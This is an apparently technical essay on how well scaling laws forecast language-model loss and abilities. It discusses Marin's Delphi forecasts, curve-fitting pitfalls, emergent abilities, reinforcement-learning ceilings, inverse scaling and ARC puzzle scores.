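The best-documented forecast of a large run comes from Delphi, which the Marin project released in May 2026. Marin trains language models in public and registers its predictions in advance. Delphi consists of a recipe that sets the model configuration for any compute budget, the models trained with that recipe, and a scaling law that predicts the loss of the larger models from that of the smaller ones.

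*Meta Models* (2026), which reanalysed the data, reports 81 pilot runs with budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ operations. Seven larger runs served as the test. Three used 10²¹ operations, three used 10²², and one used 10²³, about 300 times the largest pilot budget. The model from that last run has 25 billion parameters in 51 layers and was trained on 628 billion tokens, according to Marin's *About Delphi*. The registered forecast of its final loss was within 0.2% of the result.

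Marin kept a great deal fixed:

- the architecture, a standard transformer design called Qwen 3
- the optimiser, AdamH, a variant of Adam that holds the overall size of each weight matrix constant
- the data, a mixture of web text, code and mathematical writing from three public collections
- the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces from a list of 128,256 tokens
- the length of the training passages, at 4,096 tokens
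- the learning-rate schedule, which rises over the first 10% of training and falls to zero over the last 20%

As the sizes of the model and dataset changed, settings such as the learning rate were adjusted by a rule. One part of the rule multiplies the learning rate by (2.5 billion/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens. For 628 billion tokens, this factor is about 0.19. Without such a rule, someone would have had to retune the largest run by hand, and the forecast would have depended on how well they did it.

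Stating the error as a percentage of the total loss makes any forecast look more accurate, because much of that loss is a floor that scaling doesn't reduce. It is better to compare the error with the improvement that Marin had to predict. In the Chinchilla fit, going from the largest pilot budget to 10²³ operations lowers the loss by about 0.45. For a loss between 2 and 3, an error of 0.2% is about 0.005, or roughly 1% of that improvement, which is still an excellent result.

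The prediction may also have been slightly lucky. *Meta Models* gives the Delphi team's average error over all seven test runs as 0.0182, several times larger than 0.2% of the loss. Marin also trained only one model at the largest size, so nobody knows how much a different seed would have changed its loss.

The choice of formula mattered too. *Meta Models* fitted the ordinary Chinchilla formula to the same 81 pilot runs, and its average error on the test runs was 0.149, eight times the Delphi team's error and more than the reduction in loss from a tenfold increase in compute at this scale. A general-purpose method based on decision trees, with no scaling law built in, had an error of 0.128. The best result, 0.0093, came from using the Chinchilla formula for the broad trend and a neural network to correct its errors. Without the formula, the network's error rose to 0.053. *Meta Models* made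 these comparisons after the results were known, so the 0.0093 is weaker evidence than a registered forecast. Still, the comparisons suggest that the data contain a regularity that a careless fit can miss.

Similar forecasts work outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models of particle collisions trained with up to 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. It then predicted, to within 1%, the losses of five larger models trained with up to 113 times as much compute. *Universal scaling law* (2026) extends the idea from the final loss to the whole course of training, and to other measurements such as the size of the weights. If that works reliably, a developer could notice that a run is going wrong long before it ends.

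### Two curves that agree on every pilot run

Not every forecaster can expect Delphi's accuracy. Suppose two people fit a scaling law to the same pilot runs. One gets a loss of 1.7 + 1.3x^(−0.134) and the other gets 1.9 + 1.1x^(−0.171), where x is compute as a multiple of the smallest run's.

| Compute x | 1.7 + 1.3x^(−0.134) | 1.9 + 1.1x^(−0.171) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.000 | 0 |
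| 10 | 2.655 | 2.642 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 2.401 | 2.400 | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 2.215 | 2.238 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 2.078 | 2.128 | 2.4% |
| 100,000 | 1.978 | 2.054 | 3.8% |

Between x = 1 and x = 100, the curves differ by at most about 0.013. If the pilot losses vary by 0.01 between random seeds, nobody can tell which curve is right. The first curve has a lower floor than the second but approaches it more slowly, and over a short range these differences nearly cancel.

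At x = 100,000 the curves are only about 4% apart, but the second curve needs about fifty times more compute to reach the first curve's prediction of 1.978. At around x = 1.2 million, the first curve falls below 1.9, which the second curve never does.

Lourie and colleagues found this problem in real models. They fitted several scaling laws, each to a separate sample of 128 training runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed well near the data, but their floors varied widely. They conclude that estimates of the floor are unreliable until the loss starts to level off.

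Even when the floor is known, an error in the exponent makes the forecast wrong. Zhao and Ren explain that the effect grows in proportion to the logarithm of the distance forecast. If the exponent is off by 0.01, the predicted excess loss is off by about 6% at 300 times the compute of the largest pilot run, and by about 15% at a million times.

An error range can leave out much of the uncertainty in a prediction. Zhao and Ren illustrate a 90% range that widens with distance from the pilot runs, but the calculation assumes that the floor and the power law are correct. The range therefore covers noise in the pilot runs but not the possibility that the formula is wrong. This makes it too narrow far outside the fitted data, where that possibility matters most.

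*Ambiguous Fits* (2026) proposes a more cautious method and applies it to four sets of scaling data, including Delphi's 81 pilot runs. The method measures how closely the best curve fits the pilot runs, keeps every curve that fits almost as well, and searches these for the highest predicted loss. In the example above, any tolerance that allowed for seed noise would include both curves, so the forecaster would have to report both predictions.

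### Mistakes in tuning and fitting

Small models can also give a bad forecast if their training settings, such as the learning rate, are poorly chosen. Lourie and colleagues tried many combinations of settings for each small model and fitted a curve to the best results. With 4 combinations at each size, no scaling law was visible, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to fit. A law appeared clearly with 64, but they needed 256 to fit it accurately.

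Larger models are less sensitive to their training settings. About 8% of the combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss in a model with 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. Poor tuning therefore causes the largest errors in the smallest pilot runs, which changes the slope of the fitted curve. Tuning the smallest models takes little compute, since they train in under an hour on one graphics chip.

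This explains some of the scepticism about small experiments. Other researchers had reported that scaling laws based on models with fewer than 100 million parameters were unreliable. Lourie and colleagues argue that the laws existed but few people had searched hard enough to find them. Their own laws extrapolated well over about one order of magnitude in model size, and they don't recommend extrapolating much further from the curve alone.

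Another kind of error survives even with perfect data. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, examined a popular method from the Chinchilla work for choosing the size of a model:

1. Pick several compute budgets. For each one, train models of different sizes, giving the larger models less text so that every run costs the same.
2. Plot loss against the logarithm of model size for each budget, fit a parabola, and take its lowest point as the best size.
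3. Fit a power law to the best sizes and extend it to the budget of the large run.

The real loss curve is usually not symmetrical like a parabola. The loss rises because of the term A/N^α when the model is too small, and because of B/D^β when it is too large. Unless α equals β, it rises faster on one side than on the other, which shifts the bottom of the fitted parabola away from the true best size.

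Czech and colleagues generated losses from the published Chinchilla formula without noise, and the method was still off by 0.3% when the models ranged from half to twice the best size, and by 4.1% when they ranged from a sixteenth to sixteen times the best size. The exponent was still correct because the proportional error was the same at every budget.

Real experiments can do worse, for instance when the sizes tested are not centred on the best one. Czech and colleagues applied the same method to data points read off a published chart for Llama 3, Meta's family of open models. It overestimated the best number of training tokens by about 60% compared with a direct fit of the whole formula. For a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, they estimated that this error would waste 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million. When they filtered out the badly placed data, the two methods nearly agreed.

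A 60% error in the amount of data wastes only 6.5% of the compute because the loss curve is nearly flat around its lowest point. With an exponent of 0.15, losing 6.5% of the compute raises the excess loss by only about 1%. The Kaplan episode was a more extreme example. An accurate forecast of loss is therefore poor evidence that developers have divided their compute budget well between model size and data.

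### Bends beyond the pilot runs

All of these fits assume that one power law holds from the smallest pilot run to the target. Caballero and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). Their formula joins several power laws with smooth bends. With a single bend it reads

L(x) = E + A·x^(−a)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−b·f)

The excess loss falls with exponent a well below x = d and with exponent a + b well above it. The number f sets how gradual the bend is. This form can fit curves that an ordinary scaling law can't, including some where performance gets worse before it improves.

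A bend is easier to describe than to predict. If a = 0.15, b = −0.10, f = 1 and d = 10,000, the exponent falls from 0.15 to 0.05 as x passes through the bend. When the largest pilot run is at x = 100, the bend has changed its excess loss by only 0.1%, too little for any experiment to detect. At x = 1,000,000, the excess loss is 59% higher than a forecast that omits the bend. With a positive b, the same forecast would be too pessimistic.

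A more flexible formula doesn't solve this, because the pilot runs have to determine every adjustable number in it. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) illustrates the problem with the Pythia models, using the five smallest, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, as pilots for models of up to 12 billion. One candidate formula, a sum of three power laws, has seven adjustable numbers, which five model sizes can't determine. Training more sizes in between wouldn't help either if the losses lie close to a single power law, because many combinations of the three terms would then fit them about equally well.

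The forecaster has to choose between a simple formula that can't capture changes in the trend and a flexible one whose parameters the data can't determine precisely. Delphi's success is evidence that the simple formula was a good choice for that training recipe up to 10²³ operations, but it is little evidence about how well the formula would work at 10²⁶.

### Recipes that change places

Comparing two recipes means extrapolating two curves, so their errors add up. Their ranking can also change with scale. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay and colleagues at Google trained ten architectures at a range of sizes and found that the best one at one size was not always the best at another. The ordinary transformer improved most reliably with scale, although it wasn't the best at every size.

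Lourie and colleagues tested whether small experiments could answer a question the field had already answered, which was where to put a transformer's normalisation layers. These layers keep the numbers passing through the network in a stable range. The original design placed them after each block of computation ("post-norm"), while later designs place them before it ("pre-norm"). The field took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm, partly because its advantage is greatest in deep models, which are expensive to test.

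Researchers compared pre-norm and post-norm transformers by training both kinds with 4 million and 34 million parameters, fitting a curve to each kind, and checking the curves against models with 134 million. Pre-norm scaled better over the sizes they tested. They tried at least 128 combinations of settings each time, but the whole comparison took no more compute than a handful of training runs with a billion parameters.

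Beyond those sizes, post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm if each design had its own floor, but pre-norm stayed ahead if they shared one. At large enough sizes, comparing two scaling laws amounts to comparing their floors, which are the hardest numbers to estimate accurately from the pilot runs.

Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm anyway, partly because it was easier to tune at every size. A theoretically better design will perform worse in practice if nobody can find settings that make it work. Their choice seems sensible and matches what the field does today. But they didn't base it on the curves alone, even with hundreds of runs and only one difference between the designs. A forecaster would have even less reason to assume a common floor for a design that shares little with the transformer.

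### New recipes need new forecasts

Marin's next run shows how much a forecast for one training recipe can leave out. In spring 2026, Marin trained a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for any one token, again using 10²³ operations. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the predicted loss as 2.252. The actual loss was lower, and *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) puts it within 1% of the prediction.

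Hall also reports that the new recipe was 6.7 times as efficient as Delphi's in theory, and 3.6 times as efficient on the chips Marin used. With an exponent of 0.15, a 6.7-fold gain in compute removes about a quarter of the excess loss. Marin could not have predicted this improvement from the Delphi curve, even though the curve was accurate to 0.2%. It had to run new pilots with the new recipe to predict the new model's loss.

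Still, the new recipe also followed a smooth curve, which the same small team found and forecast within months. A forecaster who had extended the Delphi curve, assuming the recipe would not change, would have been too pessimistic.

Making training runs predictable also took work. Hall recalls that Marin launched an earlier 32-billion-parameter model on largely untested settings. Its loss spiked repeatedly, and the team had to change the architecture partway through. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports no spikes in the 129-billion-parameter run or in Snowball, a later mixture-of-experts model that also landed within 1% of its target. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that Snowball's base model used a tenth of the compute of the 32-billion-parameter model and beat it on the tests Marin had published with that earlier model.

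Marin's largest run so far is for a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), a Chinese press report, puts the run's compute at about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The team first trained four pilot models with 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters, for about 1% of the full run's cost.

Early tests also found faults. Dial describes a learning rate, used for the weights that turn tokens into numbers, that looked fine at its usual value. At that value, the largest jump in the slope was about 6 times the typical size. Raising the learning rate by 20% increased the jump to about 60 times the typical size, and raising it by 40% increased it to about 700 times. The team changed how it trained those weights before the main run. A scaling law fitted to final losses would not have revealed the problem, because the losses at the usual setting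 were normal.

Dial acknowledges that this caution made it harder to justify a very different design. The earlier runs had shown that the existing design was stable. That evidence would not have carried over to a design that departed far from it, so such a design would have needed a larger advantage to be worth the risk. Hooker's argument about hardware suggests that researchers stay with one recipe because of the chips they own. Accurate forecasts can also help keep a field on one recipe, since a developer who can make only one expensive run will prefer a design whose result is known in advance.

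The 535-billion-parameter run, which finished training on 5 November 2026, is a looser test than Delphi. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) explains that the registered prediction came from runs 300 times smaller and that the team planned to keep improving the model during training. The team therefore treated the prediction as the least the model should achieve. Because the team did change the data mixture partway through, beating the forecast would be a good result but would not measure how well a fixed curve extrapolates.

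Changing the training data causes a deeper problem, because models with the same loss may then have different abilities. Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when their losses are equal, even if their architectures differ.

Training after the text-prediction stage can also make a model more capable without lowering its loss. OpenAI recently published its own loss measurements for a series of models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from this later training and from models that reason before they answer. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

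These measurements are imperfect. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out text to measure with, and the way its models split text into tokens changed over the period. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact. But if the flat stretch is real, a perfect forecast of OpenAI's loss from 2023 to 2025 would have predicted almost no progress, although its models improved a great deal in those years.

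## From lower loss to new abilities

People who use an AI system care about what it can do, and a scaling law for loss has no term for that. In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor based much of their case against extrapolation on this gap. They argued roughly as follows:

1. Scaling laws describe only how well a model predicts the next word.
2. Users care about new abilities, and no comparable law governs when those appear.
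3. Larger models have gained new abilities so far, but scaling laws give no assurance that this will continue.

The premise about prediction is correct. Researchers have tested the premise about abilities, which is an empirical claim, in several ways. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that new abilities would become predictable if somebody found a measure that changes smoothly as models grow. They doubted that such a measure would be easy to find, especially for tasks that combine several skills.

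### Sudden jumps in ability

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and argues that extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not predict it. In arithmetic, for example, small models got almost every answer wrong, but scores rose steeply once models were large enough.

A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo) traced many of these jumps to how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer takes ten steps and counts as correct only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

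| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90.4% |

When accuracy per step rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the chance of getting a whole ten-step answer right rises from about 11% to 60%. Progress therefore looks steady when researchers count wrong steps, but looks like almost nothing followed by a jump when they count perfect answers. Short tests exaggerate the effect. A model with an accuracy of 0.6 per step will more likely than not score zero on a test of 100 questions, although it would get about 60 right out of 10,000.

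The same reasoning connects ability to loss. A model gives the right token a probability of e^(−loss), where the loss is measured on the answer itself, so it gets all L tokens of an answer right with a probability of about e^(−L × loss). If that loss falls smoothly, the success rate rises along an S-shaped curve that is steeper for longer answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by having four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When the researchers counted wrong tokens instead of perfect answers, the jumps disappeared, although the models' outputs were the same. Using more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the jumps another researcher had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, appeared under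 just two scores, one that gives credit only for an exact match and one that gives credit only for choosing the correct option.

However, a smooth score isn't always useful. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an addition problem in which one wrong digit leaves the answer off by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) raises a similar objection with a word-unscrambling task. The number of wrong tokens fell at first and then levelled off, and it poorly predicted how many words the models got exactly right. The researchers also tried a smooth score that compares numerical representations of the model's answer and the right one. They concluded that even a precise forecast of this score would be too noisy to yield a useful forecast of correct answers.

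Some jumps in performance also remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. Performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a threshold. This was true for the share of correct answers, the probability of the correct answer, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the probabilities that a model gives to the options.

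For forecasting, whether a jump in ability can be predicted from weaker models matters more than whether it is steep. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) re-examined four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent. Earlier graphs sometimes showed only about five models across many orders of magnitude of scale. With many more models, the apparent jumps became steep but smooth S-curves. Models that scored only slightly above chance were often enough to forecast where the steep part would begin. This is good evidence that not every jump is unpredictable, but such forecasts still require some models that have begun to succeed.

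### Why multiple-choice scores are erratic

Multiple-choice exam scores are hard to forecast, even though a model only has to pick one of a few answers. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains that the scores depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong answers as well as the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and the most likely wrong answer 0.01, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. A larger model gives them 0.06 and 0.08. The loss on the correct answer has fallen from 3.9 to 2.8, but the larger model picks the wrong option. A scaling law for the correct answer could predict its rise from 0.02 to 0.06, but not the wrong answer's rise from 0.01 to 0.08.

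The researchers measured this effect in five model families on twelve exams. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation between compute and the log-probability of the correct answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Once they took the wrong options into account, it was that high for only about 40%. The Brier score also depends on the wrong options, so it remained hard to predict from compute even though it changes smoothly.

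Some of the trouble comes from how researchers pose the questions. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models using 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations each and compared formats for MMLU questions. When the models chose a letter from a list of options, scale explained only 28% of the variation in their loss on the answers. When they continued the question with the text of an answer, scale explained 68%, but the best accuracy fell from 82% to 58%. A third format listed the options but scored each letter together with the full text of its option. Scale then explained 61% of the variation, and the best accuracy was 81%.

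Held and colleagues used the improved format to fit an S-curve that converts loss into accuracy. The curve also worked for models from three other families left out of the fit. They conclude that the erratic curves in earlier work came largely from the choice of prompts and scores. MMLU had been one of the best-known examples of unpredictable emergence, so this result is substantial evidence for extrapolation.

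### How often tasks follow a trend

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues to count how often a task's score follows a simple trend as loss falls. Only 18, or 39%, improved predictably. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, improved with a lot of scatter, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

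They identified several reasons why such trends fail or change:

- **The text used to measure loss.** Two sets of models, one trained on the web text collection C4 and the other on a broader collection called RedPajama, did equally well on a sentence-completion task when their losses on C4 were equal. When the researchers measured loss on computer code instead, training on C4 seemed to give much better results for the same loss. On another task, changing the text reversed which collection looked better.
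- **The details of the test.** Scores on a common-sense quiz changed direction in one study but followed a clean trend in another. The studies differed in their prompts, model designs and number of answer options.
- **The range of models.** A reading task showed no trend in a study whose models had similar losses, but a trend appeared across a wider range.

The 39% figure is approximate because Lourie and colleagues sorted the curves using informal definitions. They also counted a flat stretch followed by a jump as a failure, even though an S-curve might fit it. They suggest that better methods could overcome many of these difficulties, much as training neural networks went from notoriously difficult to routine.

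Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got much better results by controlling the recipe. At Apple, they ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, all with the same basic design and most with the same mixture of web text, code and mathematics. For a fixed ratio of data to model size, they fitted accuracy Q directly to compute C:

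−ln Q = A/C^α

On multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues first rescaled Q so that guessing scored zero. If A/C^α is 4 for the smallest model and α is 0.2, successive tenfold increases in compute raise accuracy from 2% to 8%, 20%, 37%, 53% and 67%. The gains grow at first and then shrink, although the formula has no threshold at which an ability appears. The researchers chose the formula because it fitted the data, but the ten-step example also implies it if the loss on the answer falls as a power law with no floor.

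They fitted the curve to runs with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over 12 tests was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems. Predicting the loss first and then converting it to accuracy gave much larger errors, because mistakes in the two steps compounded.

These results also have limits. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, so the method can't predict when a model will begin to succeed. Models trained only on C4 stayed near chance on code and mathematics, however well they did on general questions. The researchers also didn't test mixture-of-experts models or the effects of later training. And a 6.7-fold increase is small compared with the roughly 300-fold increase that the Delphi forecast of loss covered.

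In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for thousands of released models that different developers had trained in different ways. They estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed at a given amount of pretraining compute, rather than the average score. For models pretrained with 10²⁴ operations, this attainable score was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on difficult mathematics problems.

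Curves fitted to older models also described newer ones on four of six tests, where the share of newer models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the old limits. The attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% among the earliest models to 94% among the latest. Some of this rise could reflect training on more data, since model size is only one part of compute, but better training recipes probably contributed a lot. A forecaster who took the old mathematics curve as a limit would have been much too pessimistic.

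The three studies tested different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Lourie and colleagues asked whether performance on an arbitrary task follows a simple trend. Krajewski and colleagues controlled the training recipe and predicted the performance of larger models on tasks where smaller ones had already begun to succeed. Zhang and colleagues let the recipe vary and compared newer models with older ones at similar amounts of compute, so their main test extrapolated over time but not to larger scales. None of the studies shows that an arbitrary ability can be predicted for a much larger model trained with a new recipe.

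### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs its own curves, because it trains a model to succeed at tasks instead of to predict text. Success can't exceed 100%, so Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose R₀ is 0.2 and B is 1. A recipe with a ceiling of 0.6 and a midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours (hours on one chip) reaches 0.40 at 4,000 hours and 0.52 at 16,000. A recipe with a ceiling of 0.5 and a midpoint of 1,000 hours reaches 0.44 at 4,000 hours and 0.48 at 16,000, so it is ahead at the first point and behind at the second.

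Khatri and colleagues found this pattern in real models, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Longer answers and larger batches of problems both slowed a model's early progress but raised its ceiling. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Repeated runs of the team's best recipe suggest a margin of error of about 0.02, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

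This gives some support to the single-basin objection, but researchers can extrapolate each recipe and choose the better one, as they can with the crossing loss curves. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. The ceilings also depend on the starting model and the rest of the recipe. A larger model outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, and the more precise arithmetic made little difference to the smaller model once the team had combined its best choices.

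Their main forecasts were for new problems from the same collection as the training problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of abilities in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They fitted two formulas to the first 200 steps of training, then continued training to step 350, which used nearly twice as much compute. One formula was an S-curve. The other, which researchers at Meta and elsewhere had used, gives the same gain for every tenfold increase in compute and has no ceiling.

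The S-curve and the formula without a ceiling were often nearly identical over the first 200 steps. After that, a model trained on mathematics stayed closer to the formula without a ceiling, while a model trained on both mathematics and coding levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning. The early part of a run may therefore not show whether a ceiling is near, just as pilot runs may not determine the floor of a loss curve.

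It is also unclear how much reinforcement learning creates new abilities and how much it makes existing ones more reliable. Suppose a model solves one problem on 40% of attempts and another on 1%. Given a thousand attempts at each, it would almost certainly solve both. If training changes these rates to 90% and 0%, the average success rate per attempt more than doubles, but the model can now solve only the first problem.

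Cheng and colleagues often found that after reinforcement learning, models did better at mathematics on one attempt but solved fewer problems in 1,024 attempts. On the BoxNet task, however, one model improved from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. After training, this model used fewer approaches per question on average, but 12.7% of its answers used an approach that was absent from 16 answers by the original model. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the original model could never have used that approach. So reinforcement learning can broaden the range of problems a model solves within a given number of attempts, but a higher success rate on one attempt doesn't prove that it has.

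### Tasks that get worse with scale

Some scores fall as models grow, which is called inverse scaling. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, collected 11 examples through a public contest. In one, the model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking. For instance, someone takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5, and happens to win. The bet was still bad, because it loses about $90 on average. But in the sample bets the model sees first, the good bets all win and the bad bets all lose, so a model can learn to judge bets by their outcomes.

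In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tried the contest's 11 tasks on models trained with up to five times as much compute. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. They suggest that many of the tasks contain an easier, distracting task, and that small models can do neither, medium-sized models do the distracting one, and only large models can ignore it. Extending the original downward trends would have given the wrong prediction for most of these tasks.

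Inverse scaling still occurs in newer models. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that on 115 of 1,485 problems, models with up to 10 billion parameters did better than models with at least 70 billion. The smaller models averaged 66% on these problems and the larger ones 42%. Selection explains part of this gap, because the researchers picked out the problems on which the smaller models had done better. The share of such problems, only 7.7% of the total, is more informative than the gap.

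*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) studied models that process both images and text, and found inverse scaling, where larger models do worse than smaller ones, in a minority of comparisons. The researchers retested 375 of these cases after asking the models to reason step by step. The larger models then correctly answered 43.5% of the questions they had lost, and the smaller models' typical lead disappeared. In 96 cases, though, the smaller model kept a clear lead, so the way the larger models answered explains only part of the problem.

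McKenzie and colleagues suggest that flaws in the training objective and data are one cause. This supports a limited version of the different-problem view, since a model that gets better at predicting human text can also get better at reproducing human mistakes. The reversals make it less likely that these flaws set a permanent limit.

### Which explanation fits the irregular curves?

Irregular curves might mean that training runs end in different basins, that researchers are using a poor measure, or that average loss is a poor guide to particular abilities. The first explanation has the weakest evidence. When researchers trained small transformers to add long numbers, runs with some seeds succeeded and others failed. But if models split this way on most tests, Krajewski and colleagues would probably have seen far more scatter across their separately trained models. Different basins also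 can't explain a jump that disappears when researchers rescore the same outputs.

Poor measures explain many of the sudden jumps and some of the noise in multiple-choice exams, but not why abilities improve at different rates under the same measure. Held and colleagues measured loss on written English from different countries. As models grew, the gap between Canadian and American English narrowed, while the gaps for Nigerian and Sri Lankan English widened. The rate of improvement correlated closely with the number of English speakers online in each country, a rough guide to how much of their writing was in the training data.

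*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that average loss leaves out useful information. The researchers trained a small neural network to forecast a model's later scores on 66 tasks from the first fifth of its training run. Using the model's earlier scores and its predictions for individual tokens, the network had an average error of 2.0 percentage points. An S-curve based on average loss had an error of 3.6 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss. A version of the network given only earlier scores usually did better than one also given averages of the token predictions.

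The mismatch between average loss and particular abilities therefore seems to be the main problem, and poor measures make it worse. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that forecasting loss is not the same as forecasting abilities. But many abilities follow regular curves of their own once models begin to succeed, especially when the recipe stays the same. The S-curves that Hu and colleagues tested had about four times as much error on unfamiliar model families as on new seeds of a familiar recipe. Abilities are hardest to forecast when every existing model still scores no better than chance, because there is no curve to extend.

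## Tests on problems the training data does not contain

Most of the exams in these forecasts cover familiar subjects, so developers can raise a model's score by training it on more material like the questions. Chollet objects that developers can increase a model's skill by adding training data. Addressing his objection requires problems whose answers aren't in that data. The best candidates are previously unanswered research questions and puzzles with newly invented rules.

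### How an ARC puzzle works

Each puzzle in the first two versions of ARC has two to six pairs of coloured grids, and an unknown rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For example, one pair might show a red cell at the top of the first grid and at the bottom of the second. The rule could be that objects fall, or that every coloured cell moves to the bottom row. If another pair shows a blue cell and a red cell that start in the same column and end up stacked at the bottom with blue on top, only the falling rule fits both pairs.

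The solver then gets a new grid and has to draw the complete result. A grid can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. Even a 3-by-3 grid can be coloured in a billion ways, so a random guess will almost never be right. As Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) explains, people can often see the pattern quickly, but the rule changes from one puzzle to the next.

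Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize foundation to run the tests, and it has released three versions of them. The last column of the table comes from the foundation's list of results.

| Version | Released | Early scores of language models | Best score by 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98.5% |
| 2 | 2025 | 0% (GPT-4.5) to about 2% (o3) | 95.8% |
| 3 | March 2026 | 0% to 0.37% | 100% |

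### Versions 1 and 2

Making language models larger barely raised their scores on version 1. Scores took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o (Chollet, quoted in Willison 2024). OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, then scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's $10,000 compute limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute, a gain of about 5 points per tenfold increase. Most of the improvement over GPT-4o came at the smaller budget, so it was mainly due to the new recipe.

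Chollet called o3 a surprising step up and said it could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier GPT models never had. But OpenAI had also trained o3 on the public practice puzzles. Cognizant's experiment shows how much such training can achieve without scale. Its network, trained from scratch on ARC data, solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles with only 75 million parameters. GPT-3, which scored zero, is about 2,300 times larger. Training and testing Cognizant's network took a little over four hours on one chip.

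According to The Decoder, version 1 showed the limits of scaling. Chollet also said in a 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, that large-scale pretraining had plateaued on true generalisation.

Version 2 tests whether a system can combine concepts it already knows in new ways. ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. Cognizant's small network scored only about 17% on this version, so skill at the first set of puzzles carried over poorly.

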